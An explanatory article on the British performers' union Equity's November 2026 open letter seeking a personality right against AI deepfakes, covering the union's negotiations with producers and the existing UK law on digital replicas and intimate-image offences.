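# The November 2026 open letter by British actors on AI deepfakes and personality rights

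## Who organised the letter, who signed it, and why then?

In November 2026 Equity, the British performers' union, published an open letter in which performers ask the government to protect people from AI copies through a "personality right", a new legal right to control the use of one's own likeness, voice and manner. The signatories also accuse AI companies of stealing artistic work to train their models. Signing opened on 19 November, and on 30 November the union publicised the best-known signatories. Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen featured in the headlines, which included Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

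The letter is addressed to Lisa Nandy, the Culture Secretary, who heads the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Equity has about 50,000 members, according to Morning Star's *Equity urges members to vote to protect them from AI abuses* (2025), and much of its work is bargaining over performers' minimum pay and conditions. In film and television it bargains with Pact, the Producers Alliance for Cinema and Television, a trade body representing most British production companies. The letter makes no demand of Pact, but it is easier to understand knowing that Equity had already spent more than two years trying to get AI protections from the producers.

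### Replicas, deepfakes and scans

A digital replica is an AI-generated copy of a real person's face, body, voice or manner. The term does not imply wrongdoing, because an actor may agree to a replica for a fee, for example so that a film can show a character thirty years younger. A deepfake is a digital replica that passes for a real recording. The signatories object to unauthorised and malicious deepfakes. Equity's negotiators also deal with "synthetic performers", which The Canary's *Equity to ballot members over use of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes as artificially generated performers rather than copies of real ones. A right over one's own likeness would not obviously cover synthetic performers, since they need not resemble anyone in particular.

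A production company usually starts by scanning an actor's face and body on set, and the effects team builds a digital double from the data. Tabahriti, reporting for Reuters in December 2025, listed crowd scenes, stunt work, de-ageing and virtual performances among the uses. The actor is present for the scan and has a contract with the people carrying it out.

A stranger can imitate an actor without the actor's involvement or a scan. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which could imitate a speaker from a single 15-second recording. The following month researchers at Microsoft showed VASA-1, which turned one photograph and a clip of speech into a video of the person talking. Both companies held their systems back from general release because of the scope for misuse. The systems are now more than two years old, which is a long time in this field. A working actor has hours of clean,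 well-lit material in public, far more than either system required. Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, said in a statement on 30 September (Equity, 2026) that the entertainment industries are "high-risk areas" because so many people can get hold of recordings of performers' work. He added that the risk exists for anyone, famous or not.

### The signatures

The letter is hosted on Megaphone UK, a petition site for union campaigns. Its page, *Protect Performers*, logs the time at which the number of signatures passes each round number. The tenth signature arrived at about 17:15 on 19 November and the fiftieth that evening, but the hundredth did not arrive until the morning of 21 November. On 23 November the count passed 500 at 17:22 and 1,000 at 17:36. It reached 5,000 on the morning of 25 November.

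Five hundred people signed in fourteen minutes, which suggests a mass email to members, though this is a guess. The log shows that the first 5,000 people signed several days before the press published the famous names on 30 November, so that coverage did not produce those signatures.

Reports that day gave two totals. McKellen, Winslet and the others were among "the 5,000 members" of Equity who had signed, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026). Bryant (2026), in TheWrap's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, put the figure at more than 6,000 people. The two figures are compatible, because the petition passed 5,000 on a Wednesday morning and could easily have passed 6,000 by the following Monday night. The last milestone on the public log was "5,000".

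The description of the signatories as "members" is less well supported. The letter opens in the name of "performers, creative workers, members and supporters" of the union, so signatories need not belong to Equity, and the public count does not show how many do. If all 6,000 signatories were members, they would make up about an eighth of the union, but the true share is probably somewhat lower. That is still a large response for a letter eleven days old, though the votes Equity has held on AI are better evidence of what performers think.

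The list of names that went to the press is much shorter. The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026) reproduces it in full, and it has 25 people on it. Eleven of them hold office in the union:

- Fleming as general secretary and Lynda Rooke as president
- the vice presidents Jackie Clune and Nick Fletcher, and the honorary treasurer, David John
- the trustees Alan Davies, Judi Dench, Adrian Lester, Imelda Staunton, Ruby Turner and Johnny Worthy

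The other fourteen are Blanchett, McKellen and Winslet, along with Brian Cox, Emma Thompson, Olivia Colman, Stephen Fry, Kenneth Branagh, Sally Hawkins, Naomie Harris, Olivia Williams, Lindsay Duncan, Ben Miller and Danny Mac.

Dench, the first name in several headlines, signed as a trustee of the organisation that wrote the letter, and the list of signatories gives her title. Her role hardly makes her support less real, but this was a union campaign with the union's officers at the top of the page, rather than two dozen stars independently approaching a minister. "British actors" is also a loose label for the group, since Blanchett is Australian and some of the others are better known for comedy, music or running the union than for acting.

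### How Equity got here

Equity launched its campaign "Stop AI Stealing the Show" in 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before most people had seen a convincing AI video. *Actors Act Against AI*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the campaign aimed to press the government to ban unauthorised use of a performer's AI-generated likeness. The union also published advice for artists who were taking AI work and wanted to keep some control over the results. The campaign therefore already made the central demand of the 2026 letter in outline. A name for the right and the claim that everyone should have it came later.

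The term "personality rights" was in use by May 2025, when delegates at Equity's annual conference passed a motion on a "regime of personality rights", as Morning Star reported in *Creatives need a ‘regime of personality rights’ to protect them against AI* (2025). They called on the Trades Union Congress, the federation to which most large British unions belong, to lobby the government for such a regime and push for enforcement of data protection law. Equity also committed to fighting a proposed copyright exception that would have let AI companies train on protected work. At that stage, the emphasis was on giving artists a better way to protect and license their likenesses.

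Equity was also seeking protections by contract. Its agreements with Pact set the minimum terms for most British film and television work, and it had last renegotiated them in 2021. Before the summer of 2024 it submitted a new claim that included AI. A year later Pact had made no counterproposal on AI, and Equity organised an earlier open letter, addressed to the producers. Televisual, a trade magazine, printed the text in June 2025, when 1,472 people had signed, including Tamsin Greig, Emma D'Arcy, Nicola Walker and Alan Davies. Davies also signed the letter to Nandy.

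The 2025 signatories alleged that productions had scanned thousands of performers without their informed consent. They called protection against AI training "a red line" and wrote that they would accept no deal without key protections against it.

Pact disputed this account. In a reply included in *Actors vote for strike action over AI concerns*, it said that producers tell cast members when and why they are being scanned, most commonly for editing, and follow the law on storing the results. It also said that it had offered Equity the AI terms in force in other countries, and that the union was asking for more. Both accounts of scanning could be true. A producer can tell an actor about a scan without asking for consent, and an actor who does agree may not know where the data will go in five years. Equity's definition of informed consent covers both agreement to the scan and knowledge of where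 the data will go.

By December 2025, Equity and Pact had made progress on replicas and synthetic performers but still disagreed about AI training. Equity wanted a promise that producers, content owners and third parties would not use performances or scans to train AI systems without informed consent, and it thought Pact had not given adequate assurances. It put the issue to its members in an indicative ballot. In *Equity Conducting Indicative Ballot of Members Over AI*, a short notice to Pact's member companies, Pact's Max Rumney (2025) described the talks as constructive overall.

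The ballot ran from 4 to 18 December. According to *AI in Film and TV*, a note from the London law firm Wiggin, the question was whether members would be "prepared to refuse to be digitally scanned on set" in order to win adequate protections on AI. Of those who voted, 99.6% said yes. The broadcasting trade outlet IBC reported a turnout of 75.1% among 7,732 eligible performers, while The Canary's *Equity film and TV performers demand AI protections in 99% vote* (2025) gives 7,746. On either figure, about 5,800 people voted and roughly two dozen of them said no.

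The result calls for some caution, because the union had recommended a yes vote and well-known actors had campaigned for one. The ballot was also only indicative. British law protects industrial action only after a formal statutory ballot, so a member who refused a scan on the basis of this vote would have had no legal protection. Refusing on set might also lose a performer the job, a risk that voting did not carry. Lester more or less conceded this in The Canary's *Harriet Walter, Hugh Bonneville, Adrian Lester back Equity AI campaign* (2025), where he said that young performers find it hard to question a scan on set and gave this as the reason to have minimum terms for everybody. Even so, three quarters of an electorate of freelancers voted, and almost none of them voted no. This is much stronger evidence of what British screen performers want than the petition is.

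It also seems to have partly worked. Morning Star reported that Pact made an improved offer by the deadline, with new wording on AI, and Fleming credited the members' vote. Talks continued through the spring. In April 2026 Equity sent a delegation to Los Angeles, where it attended negotiating meetings and met producers whom the Pact agreement covers. Equity was watching what terms SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, could obtain. Those came to include consent for dubbing, rules on the security and transfer of replicas, and protection against replicas that producers make without scanning anyone, as The Canary (2026) reported in June, but the Pact agreement still contained no AI protections.

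A political opening came on 30 September 2026, when Nandy promised the Labour Party conference action on abusive and non-consensual images. Equity responded the same day by publicly calling on her to back personality rights. Fleming argued that a policy on abusive images has to deal with fabricated ones as well as real ones. In the 2025 conference motion, personality rights had been a way for artists to control and license their likeness. Equity was now presenting them as a remedy for online abuse, a cause with more support in government. The letter followed seven weeks later.

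### The agreement with Pact

Three days before the letter opened for signature, Equity members began voting on a deal with the producers. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that almost 8,000 members could vote, that the ballot ran from 16 November until noon on 30 November, and that the union recommended acceptance. Equity released the names of the famous signatories on the day the ballot closed, and the A.V. Club's report indicates that the union itself drew attention to the overlap. The publicity came too late to change many votes, so its purpose was probably not to persuade members. More likely, Equity timed it for a week when AI and actors would be in the news anyway.

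The Pact terms were still an offer when the letter reached the press. If members voted yes, the terms would run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. Equity's public summary says little about the AI clauses. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026), citing the Guardian, gives the fullest account. It reports that a producer would need the performer's permission for each project that used a digital replica, and would have to pay for the use. Only people with a legitimate business need could have access to the replica. The producer could not go ahead during a strike with any use that requires the performer's consent. Without that clause, a studio could keep filming with replicas and would have little reason to settle.

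Fleming called these "the best AI provisions in the business". Equity also described them as the first collective AI protections in British film and television, and C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) repeats this claim in its headline. But in June 2026 Equity members had already approved a deal for programmes commissioned by the Welsh-language broadcaster S4C, the subject of Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*. That deal was far smaller than the Pact deal, but it already required prior informed consent for digitally recreating or reusing a performance.

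Two gaps in the offer matter more than who was first, and one of them is deletion. The trade paper Deadline, whose report Inquisitr summarised in *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), counted four AI elements in the package and said that Equity had failed to obtain safeguards on "digital replica deletion". Permission and payment rules govern how a producer uses a replica, but not whether the file continues to exist. A scan kept on a server after production ends can leak or outlast the company that made it, and the rule on access reduces that risk without removing it.

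The offer also lacks explicit protection against the use of members' performances to train AI systems, according to the Guardian's report of what Equity told them. In June 2025 the signatories had said that they would accept no deal without this protection, and the demand for it was the reason for the December ballot. Seventeen months after the signatories' statement, the union recommended the offer anyway. It may have had good reasons to accept part of what it had asked for. The package also raises minimum fees by 24% on the biggest films and 9% in television, shortens the period before performers earn further payments from repeats, and sets limits on self-taped auditions. Because members could vote yes for these other terms, a yes vote would be poor evidence that they were satisfied with the AI terms. The lack of protection against training also helps to explain why the accusation of theft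 by AI companies is so near the top of the letter to Nandy, since Equity had not been able to settle that question with the producers.

Even a perfect agreement with Pact would not have addressed the letter's main complaint. If an actor works on a series under the new terms and the producer then puts her replica into a second series without asking, the producer has broken a promise to her, and she can sue or ask the union to intervene. But if a stranger copies her voice from the broadcast episodes and uses it to sell a fraudulent investment scheme, she can't sue him for breaking a promise, because he never made her one.

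Under the principle of privity of contract, an agreement puts duties only on the people who made it. Parliament relaxed the rule for England and Wales in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which sometimes lets an outsider claim a benefit under other people's contract. Two parties still cannot impose a duty on a third by agreement between themselves. Producers can pass duties along a chain of contracts with effects houses and distributors, but those duties bind only the people who sign, and nearly all makers of malicious deepfakes have signed nothing.

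The agreement is also narrow in whom it covers. Fleming has said that 90% of British film and television is made on Equity's agreements with Pact, which leaves out a tenth of productions by the union's own figure. The signatories also claim to speak for politicians and private citizens, who have no agreement with any producer and no union to negotiate one. Only the general law can make strangers owe a duty to all of these people.

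## What does the letter ask for?

The signatories' only demand is that everyone, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", should have rights over their own personality, by which they mean voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. People would use these rights to stop others from making malicious digital replicas of them. The rest of the text on Megaphone UK consists of reasons for the demand and appeals for quick action.

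The list of attributes is broad enough to include movements. Most public argument about deepfakes concerns faces and voices, but a dancer, or an actor who plays computer-game characters, may earn a living from how they move. In performance capture, sensors record an actor's movements so that animators can apply them to another body, and the audience may never see the actor's face. A right over movements could in principle cover an AI copy of that work. Courts would find such a right hard to apply because they would have to decide whether a walk or a shrug is recognisably one person's.

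The demand covers only AI-generated replicas, so it would not restrict an impressionist who does Ian McKellen on stage. It covers making a replica as well as publishing one, so on a literal reading, a man who generates a sexual video of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop would infringe her right even if nobody else saw it.

Despite the accusation of theft, the letter makes no demand about AI training. In a note underneath, the union complains of poor enforcement of copyright and data protection law, but the signatories do not ask Nandy for licence fees, disclosure of training data or any change to copyright. A personality right would not provide these things or settle the dispute over training, because it controls copies of a person, and a company can train a model on a film without producing a copy of anyone in it.

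Licensing is missing too, although it is half of what Equity wants.

### Equity's fuller plan

Equity's plan, as Inquisitr reported it, would give professional performers a property right in their likeness, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. It would also let anyone object to unauthorised digital replicas and to false attribution. In existing copyright law, false attribution means crediting a work to an author or director who did not make it. The union presumably wants to extend the idea to AI-fabricated words and performances.

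Equity described the mechanism in more detail in a motion to the Trades Union Congress (TUC), *Motion 64 New rights to address AI-generated digital replicas*. As with copyright, a person could notify a website of an unlawful replica and require it to take the material down, and could claim compensation for commercial uses. Licences would be negotiated through existing collective bargaining. This would help Equity in its talks with Pact, because the law would require producers to get a performer's licence whether or not they had agreed to ask for one. The motion's main example is voice artists who record a session for one purpose and later find that someone has cloned their voices for another, without consent or pay.

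Equity has changed its plan since first publishing it in 2022. *Stop AI Stealing the Show*, the policy paper behind the campaign of that name, called for an image right that would survive death, with a public register like Guernsey's. Inquisitr's account of the current plan does not include a register, which would suit a celebrity with a licensing business but hardly a right that belongs to every member of the public.

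The 2022 paper also proposed a more modest reform. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, performers control recordings of their performances and copies of those recordings. Equity, following the legal scholar Mathilde Pavis, proposed that the Act should treat an AI synthesis of a live performance as a "recording" and a synthesis of a recorded one as a "copy". This would require changing only a few definitions, but it would protect only performances, so it would do little for someone who has never performed. Equity also wanted stronger moral rights, through a treaty on film and television performances that Britain had yet to implement. It repeated all these proposals, including the one for image rights, in its response to the government's consultation on AI and copyright.

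Actors already sign contracts for replicas, and the Pact offer contains terms for them. One of the union's arguments in 2022, that performers cannot make contracts authorising a synthetic performance until the law recognises a right in it, is therefore overstated. A property right would also bind people outside the contract.

### Property, moral and privacy rights

"Personality right" is a loose term. Parliament could base one on any of several kinds of right, or could combine them. The table gives the usual features of each kind.

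| | Can the holder sell it? | Can the holder refuse a use? | What money can the holder claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property right | Yes, or license it for a time; heirs can inherit it | Yes, until they sell it | Usually the fee that the user should have paid |
| Moral right | No | Yes, unless they have waived it | Compensation for the wrong |
| Privacy right | No | Only where the use intrudes on private life | Damages for intrusion and distress |

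The American right of publicity is a property right. SAG-AFTRA describes it to members as intellectual property, much like a copyright, which belongs to performers and their heirs. The union contrasts it with laws that protect privacy, emotional well-being and reputation. In Britain, holders of moral rights can waive them but cannot transfer them, according to the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*, published in March 2026.

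Suppose an actor lets an audiobook publisher clone her voice for £8,000. The publisher may use the clone to narrate one series of crime novels for two years. Ten months later, she hears the clone advertising mattresses on the radio. The publisher has supplied it to a mattress company, and the only thing wrong with the advertisement is that she never agreed to it.

A performer who answered Equity's survey for the 2022 paper reported hearing their own voice in national advertising campaigns for cars and home products. The performer was paid nothing for this and believed the contract ruled out advertising for third parties.

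The actor in the example can sue the publisher for breach of contract whatever Parliament does about personality rights. But she has no contract with the mattress company, which is free to carry on.

If she has a property right modelled on copyright, she can sue both companies, since neither had her licence for advertising. She can ask a court to stop the broadcasts and award her what she would have charged for a national campaign, which could be far more than £8,000. She doesn't have to prove that the advertisement upset her or cost her work. Any new chapter that the publisher generates after the two years run out also infringes her right.

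All of this depends on her having licensed the right rather than sold it. If she signed it over completely, the publisher owns it, the advertisement is lawful, and she may need the publisher's permission before she lets anyone else clone her voice. Another survey respondent had seen audiobook contracts under which the company would own the performer's voice forever. Such a clause has limited force at present because English law recognises no property in a voice. A new property right could give the company ownership that it could enforce against other people, including the actor.

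A moral right would avoid that danger because she could not sell it. She could object that the advertisement was an unauthorised replica, or that it falsely attributed words to her. A notice that the voice was synthetic might defeat the second objection but would not defeat the first. She could still charge for her consent. The publisher's obvious response would be to put a waiver in its standard contract, and an actor who needs the job will probably sign it. Under the present British rule on moral rights, she would then have little ground to object.

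A privacy right would be of least help to an actor who agreed to have her voice cloned and whose clone was then used in a mattress advertisement. According to Business Quarter's *Deepfake campaign demands stronger identity rights* (2026), claims for misuse of private information depend on a reasonable expectation of privacy and do not give people general control over how others reproduce their public appearance. She sells the sound of her voice to the public, and the advertisement reveals nothing about her private life. Even under a broader privacy right, she would have to explain why the advertisement distressed her when she had already agreed to a clone.

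The result is different for a schoolteacher whose pupil clones her voice for a sexual video. A property right is a poor fit because its usual measure of loss is a licence fee, and no advertiser would have paid for her voice. She needs damages for distress and the power to refuse. Performers have a market to protect, while most other people want a replica of themselves taken down, which is a good reason for Equity to ask for two rights.

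### Other proposals in Britain

Equity ran one of several British campaigns on the subject in 2026. In August a group called Save Our Voices wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, with the support of more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan, Matt Lucas and Hugh Bonneville, who had also backed Equity's ballot on scanning. The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026) reports that the group wants a statutory right protecting the voice. This demand is narrower than Equity's and reflects the position of audiobook narrators and voice-over artists, one of whom co-founded the campaign. A law on voices alone would cover the mattress advertisement but not a silent video showing an actor's face.

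The law firm Mills & Reeve launched "My Name, My Face" in September. It proposes a standalone personality right that would cover everyone's face, voice and likeness, whether or not their identity has commercial value. Its supporters include the footballers Lucy Bronze and Cole Palmer and the broadcaster and doctor Alex George, who has described fake videos and other content in which he seemed to endorse health products.

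A weakness of Equity's plan is that it could deny footballers the property right, because existing performers' rights do not cover sport. If Parliament used the same definition of a performer, Palmer could object to a replica of himself but would not have the property right, although his likeness is presumably worth more to advertisers than that of most actors. To avoid this, Equity would need to define "professional performer" more widely or give the property right to anyone who wants to use it. Mills & Reeve avoids the problem by proposing a single right for everyone, but its campaign is otherwise no more precise than the letter. Business Quarter notes that such a right would still require decisions about consent, enforcement, remedies and exceptions.

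Parliamentarians have mostly treated the matter as an issue for the creative industries. In March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended new protections against unauthorised digital replicas (Ashfords, *AI, copyright and digital replicas*, 2026). The committee wanted creators and performers to have enforceable control over the commercial use of their identity, though Wiggin notes that it did not explicitly call for personality rights. It went further than Equity by also seeking protection against AI output "in the style of" a particular creator. That could help a songwriter or an illustrator when someone imitates their work without copying their face or voice. The letter offers no remedy for such imitation.

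The most developed British alternative comes from Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University of London. Bosher's *Do deepfakes, digital replicas and human digital twins justify personality rights?* (2026) proposes amending the 1988 Act to give everyone an automatic, unregistered right over their voice, image, name and likeness. The right would cover both commercial and non-commercial uses. Bosher has since called on the government to create a new publicity right in a public petition, which Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026) reported days after the famous names appeared on Equity's letter.

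### What the letter leaves open

The letter leaves out so much detail that two people could sign it while wanting quite different laws, though nobody would expect an open letter to be as specific as a draft bill.

The signatories object to "unauthorised and malicious" replicas in their opening sentence, but their demand mentions only "malicious" ones. The TUC motion uses "harmful". Fleming's September statement for Equity called for action on "unauthorised" use, and the two-part plan uses the same word. These words would give different results as legal tests. The mattress advertisement is unauthorised and arguably harms the actor's income, but nobody involved wished her ill. If she had to prove malice, she would lose, and so would most performers whose complaint is about lost work. The maker of a sexual deepfake could also deny malice by claiming that he meant it as a joke.

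Bosher would base the law on the consent of the person copied, because the intentions of people who make replicas vary and are hard to prove. Of 430 performers who answered Equity's survey, 93% wanted protection against AI reproduction of a performance without consent. (Bosher gives this as 93% of the union's membership, which is a much larger group.) Equity probably chose "malicious" for its effect on readers, but a consent test would serve its members better.

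**Exceptions.** A wider test needs more exceptions. If every unauthorised replica is unlawful, so are a satirical video of a minister and a reconstruction in a documentary, unless Parliament exempts them. The letter proposes no exceptions. The National Union of Journalists noticed this risk in Equity's TUC motion and submitted an amendment to protect people who photograph or film for news reporting. Bosher would allow criticism, review, quotation and news reporting, and suggests borrowing exceptions for satire and parody from a Danish bill. The Lords committee also wanted to protect biography.

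**Death.** The letter does not specify how long the right would last. Equity's 2022 paper favoured a right that outlives the performer, but named no term. It cited *Rogue One* (2016), whose makers recreated the late Peter Cushing. Equity worked with his estate to make sure the film company paid. Bosher proposes 70 years after death, to match copyright. Under that term, Cushing's heirs would control his likeness until 2064 if the law covered people who had already died. Bosher reasons that copyright protects work bearing its author's personal touch, and that a personality bears one too. The analogy is rather loose, because copyright is partly a reward for creating something, and people need no such reward to have a likeness. A better argument for some protection after death is that a replica can also harm the person's relatives.

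**Signing the right away.** The UK government reports that some performers in its consultation asked for control that they could not assign to anybody else, while organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted the right to be assignable. Equity's phrase about agreed uses and periods suggests limited licences, but property rights can normally be sold outright unless a statute prevents it. Bosher wants a right that people cannot waive and that never belongs to an employer. However, the same proposal allows for a compulsory payment in exchange for any transfer of rights, so people could still, in effect, sign the right away for a fair price. A cap on the length of any licence would protect the audiobook actor more directly.

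The letter does not specify who would be liable for an unlawful replica. It could be the user who typed the request, the platform that hosts the result or the company whose model generated it. Some respondents to the government's consultation wanted users, not AI developers, to be liable. Bosher would include people who make, possess or share a deepfake, along with the platforms, websites and applications that help to generate or host it. This hardly matters for the audiobook actor, because she knows which publisher to claim against. For someone whose face appears in an anonymous scam, the platform and the AI company may be the only parties they can pursue. Notice and takedown, the method in Equity's TUC motion, puts the duty on the platform and starts once the replica is online. The signatories want to prevent replicas from being made, so the law would have to apply to the user or the AI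 company.

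## What can a person copied by AI already do under UK law?

The signatories write of lifelike digital replicas, "Currently, there are no protections in place." Inquisitr quoted this claim and corrected it, because British law already makes it a crime to create or share a fake intimate image of someone without permission. The claim is therefore false as written, but how wrong it is depends on the kind of replica.

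The UK government calls the law a "patchwork" and accepts that it contains no general right over one's own image. It says this is because realistic impersonation used to be rare and usually involved either a public figure or an obvious crime. Parliament never designed a remedy for ordinary people whom strangers can imitate quickly and convincingly.

The letter mentions performers who lose work, women who appear in sexualised fakes and politicians who are falsely quoted. Their legal positions differ, so this section follows an example of each. An insurance company clones an actor's voice from her television work and uses it in a radio advertisement. An anonymous user posts a sexual deepfake of a woman. Somebody circulates a fake video of a politician saying something she never said.

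### An advertiser clones an actor's voice

If the actor is famous, her best claim is passing off, which began as a rule that traders must not sell their own goods as somebody else's. She has to prove that she has a commercial reputation ("goodwill"), that the advertiser misled the public, and that this damaged her.

Courts have extended the rule to cover false endorsements. In *Irvine v Talksport* (2002), a radio station had sent out a promotional photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine, altered to show him listening to a radio instead of holding a mobile phone. Irvine won, and the Court of Appeal later set his damages at £25,000, the least he would have charged for a real endorsement. The case is encouraging for well-known actors because a doctored photograph of a celebrity in an advertisement is quite similar to a deepfake.

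*Fenty v Arcadia* (2015) is less encouraging. Topshop, which belonged to Arcadia, sold a T-shirt printed with a photograph of the singer Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty. The shop had the photographer's permission but not hers. She won because many buyers would have assumed she had approved the shirt. Osborne (2026), in *Deepfakes and digital replicas*, stresses that this depended heavily on the facts, because Rihanna was a style icon who had already featured in Topshop promotions. The court also held that English law gives celebrities no general right to control their image. A shop with no previous link to her might have sold the same shirt lawfully.

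So listeners must recognise the voice in the insurance advertisement and believe that the actor agreed to take part. Judi Dench could probably prove both, but an actor whom audiences vaguely remember from a hospital drama probably could not, even if she earns most of her income from voice work. The government thinks that lesser-known artists would struggle to show enough reputation. It adds that no court has yet applied passing off to an unauthorised digital replica, and that labelling a song as AI-generated might mean there was no misrepresentation.

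In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from broadcasting advertisements in which another actor mimicked his voice, but the courts refused to stop the advertisements before trial.

The darts player Luke Littler and the broadcaster Jeremy Clarkson have both registered images of their faces as trade marks, according to Osborne, who notes that nobody has tested such registrations against deepfakes. A voice is harder to protect this way. The Intellectual Property Office can register a sound clip, but the protection depends on the words in the clip, and the insurer's script would use different words.

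**Performers' rights** let an actor control copies of her recorded performances. In 2023 the government told Parliament that this control applied whatever technology was used, including AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin called this answer "something of a red herring". The insurer's clone produces sentences about home insurance that the actor never spoke, so the advertisement does not copy her performance in the hospital drama or any other earlier performance.

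By March 2026 the government had come to much the same view. Its report on copyright and AI acknowledges that performers' rights depend on a recording and do not cover the style or content of the performance. They are therefore unlikely to help against a newly generated performance. As a result, an advertiser who splices together the actor's real words from a broadcast is in more legal trouble than one who generates new words in her voice, although listeners may not hear the difference.

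Her moral rights have the same limitation. She can insist on a credit for her performance and object if someone distorts it, but both rights apply only to a performance she gave. The separate right against false attribution belongs to authors and directors.

**Copyright.** A person who is filmed, recorded or photographed usually doesn't own the copyright. The first owner is the producer for a sound recording, the producer and principal director jointly for a film, and the photographer for a photograph. A replica infringes copyright only if it reproduces a substantial part of an existing work, and a voice does not count as a work.

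The insurer did have to copy clips of the drama to make the clone, and that copying may be unlawful even if the finished advertisement is not. (Whether AI companies may train general models on such material is a separate dispute.) John Enser, a copyright and media lawyer at CMS, presumably had this copying in mind when he commented on Equity's letter. Inquisitr reports him as saying that anyone who uses an actor's voice to create a deepfake has "probably infringed someone's IP rights", but that the "someone" might be a film studio. In his view, performers themselves have "no direct protections" against replicas and would need a new law to get them.

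Enser's two statements are consistent. The insurer may well have wronged the company that made the hospital drama, and that company can sue. The actor can only ask it to sue, unless she kept rights in the recordings. The company may have little reason to spend money on a dispute about a voice-over, particularly if it hopes to make replicas itself.

**Data protection** law is the best fit for an actor who is not famous, because she does not have to show that she has a reputation or that listeners believed anything false. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, and a company needs a lawful basis for using it. An insurer that never asked her would find it hard to justify cloning her voice to sell policies. Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can object to the use, ask the insurer to erase the data, and claim compensation, including for distress.

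The main weakness is enforcement, as Equity complains in its note under the letter. The British Equity Collecting Society, which collects payments for performers, said in response to the government's consultation that the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, needed adequate resources to act. An actor who sues alone could easily spend more than she recovers. When officials asked the creative industries which existing laws they used against replicas, the industries reported some use of GDPR and very little use of any other law.

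Equity's complaint about enforcement is hard to reconcile with the letter's sentence, because it implies that a law already exists. If nobody enforces that law, victims may reasonably feel unprotected. But the remedy would be a better-funded regulator and cheaper legal claims, which a personality right would also need.

The actor's quickest option is to complain to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), whose codes prohibit advertisements that falsely imply an endorsement. The ASA cannot award damages, but the advertiser is a company with a reputation to protect, so she can probably get the advertisement taken off the air. Unless she is well known, she will find it much harder to get paid for it.

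### An anonymous user posts a sexual deepfake

Most of the recent legislation concerns sexual deepfakes. Parliament has added offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 through the Online Safety Act 2023, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. These offences apply in England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own laws on intimate images.

| Offence | In force since | Longest prison sentence |
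|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image without consent | 31 January 2024 | Six months, or two years if the sharer wanted to cause distress or to provide sexual gratification |
| Threatening to share an intimate image | 31 January 2024 | Two years |
| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | 6 February 2026 | Six months |
| Requesting such an image without consent | 6 February 2026 | Six months |
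| Making or supplying a tool for creating such images | 29 June 2026 | Three years |

The sharing offence covers a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state, so it applies even though the body in the video is not hers. For the basic offence, prosecutors must prove that the man shared the image on purpose, that she did not consent, and that he had no reasonable belief that she did. They do not have to prove malice. He can plead a reasonable excuse, but a court would probably not accept a joke as one.

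The Revenge Porn Helpline's *Intimate image abuse laws in the UK* refers people whose images were online before January 2024 to a 2015 Act. That Act excluded images that were sexual only because someone had altered them, which describes most deepfakes. The signatories' sentence would therefore have been much closer to the truth three years ago.

Since February 2026, someone who generates a sexual video of a colleague has also committed a crime, even if they show it to nobody. Asking somebody else to make one is a crime too, even if nobody does, and wherever in the world the other person is. Magistrates normally cannot try a minor offence more than six months after it happened. Parliament allowed up to three years for these two offences, which helps when a victim discovers the images late, but prosecutors must act within six months of having enough evidence.

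The offences cover only images, so they don't apply to a cloned voice in a sexual audio recording. The definition of an intimate state includes underwear but excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", so a fake that puts a woman in a bikini on a beach may be lawful under these sections even if she objects.

The newest offence covers making or supplying "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude. A court must decide whether a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the program to create fake intimate images. An app that advertises undressing women would clearly meet that test. A general image generator is a harder case, and its developer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make such images without consent. Directors who knowingly allow their company to commit the offence are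 also guilty.

None of this identifies the anonymous user. Police may be able to trace him through the platform, but that takes time, and the woman usually most urgently wants the video taken down. Since 29 June 2026, the Crime and Policing Act has required platforms to operate systems that remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person shown or someone acting for her. These systems must also remove copies that the platform identifies as the same or substantially the same. Search engines have a matching duty to keep the image out of their results.

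To use the rule, she must identify the video, give contact details and declare that her report is true and made in good faith. A platform may reject her report if it thinks the video is not intimate content or that she is not the person in it. The rule responds to a common complaint about platforms, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya has found "often slow to react" to deepfakes. A platform commits an offence if it ignores a formal decision by Ofcom, the communications regulator, requiring it to deal with intimate images.

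Ofcom has also recommended that higher-risk services use hash matching, with effect from 30 September 2026. The platform computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded image, compares it with a list of fingerprints from known abusive images, and checks any match. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) records contact with 25 high-risk services and investigations into the providers of two pornography sites, which Ofcom has not named. Several services have responded by blocking British visitors, so people elsewhere can still watch the videos. Hash matching also cannot recognise a new deepfake until somebody has reported it and added its fingerprint to a list.

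These duties apply to platforms and search engines, and some AI chatbots are neither. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act, says that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if users talk only to the chatbot and it neither searches several websites nor generates pornography. Ministers can now extend the duties to AI services.

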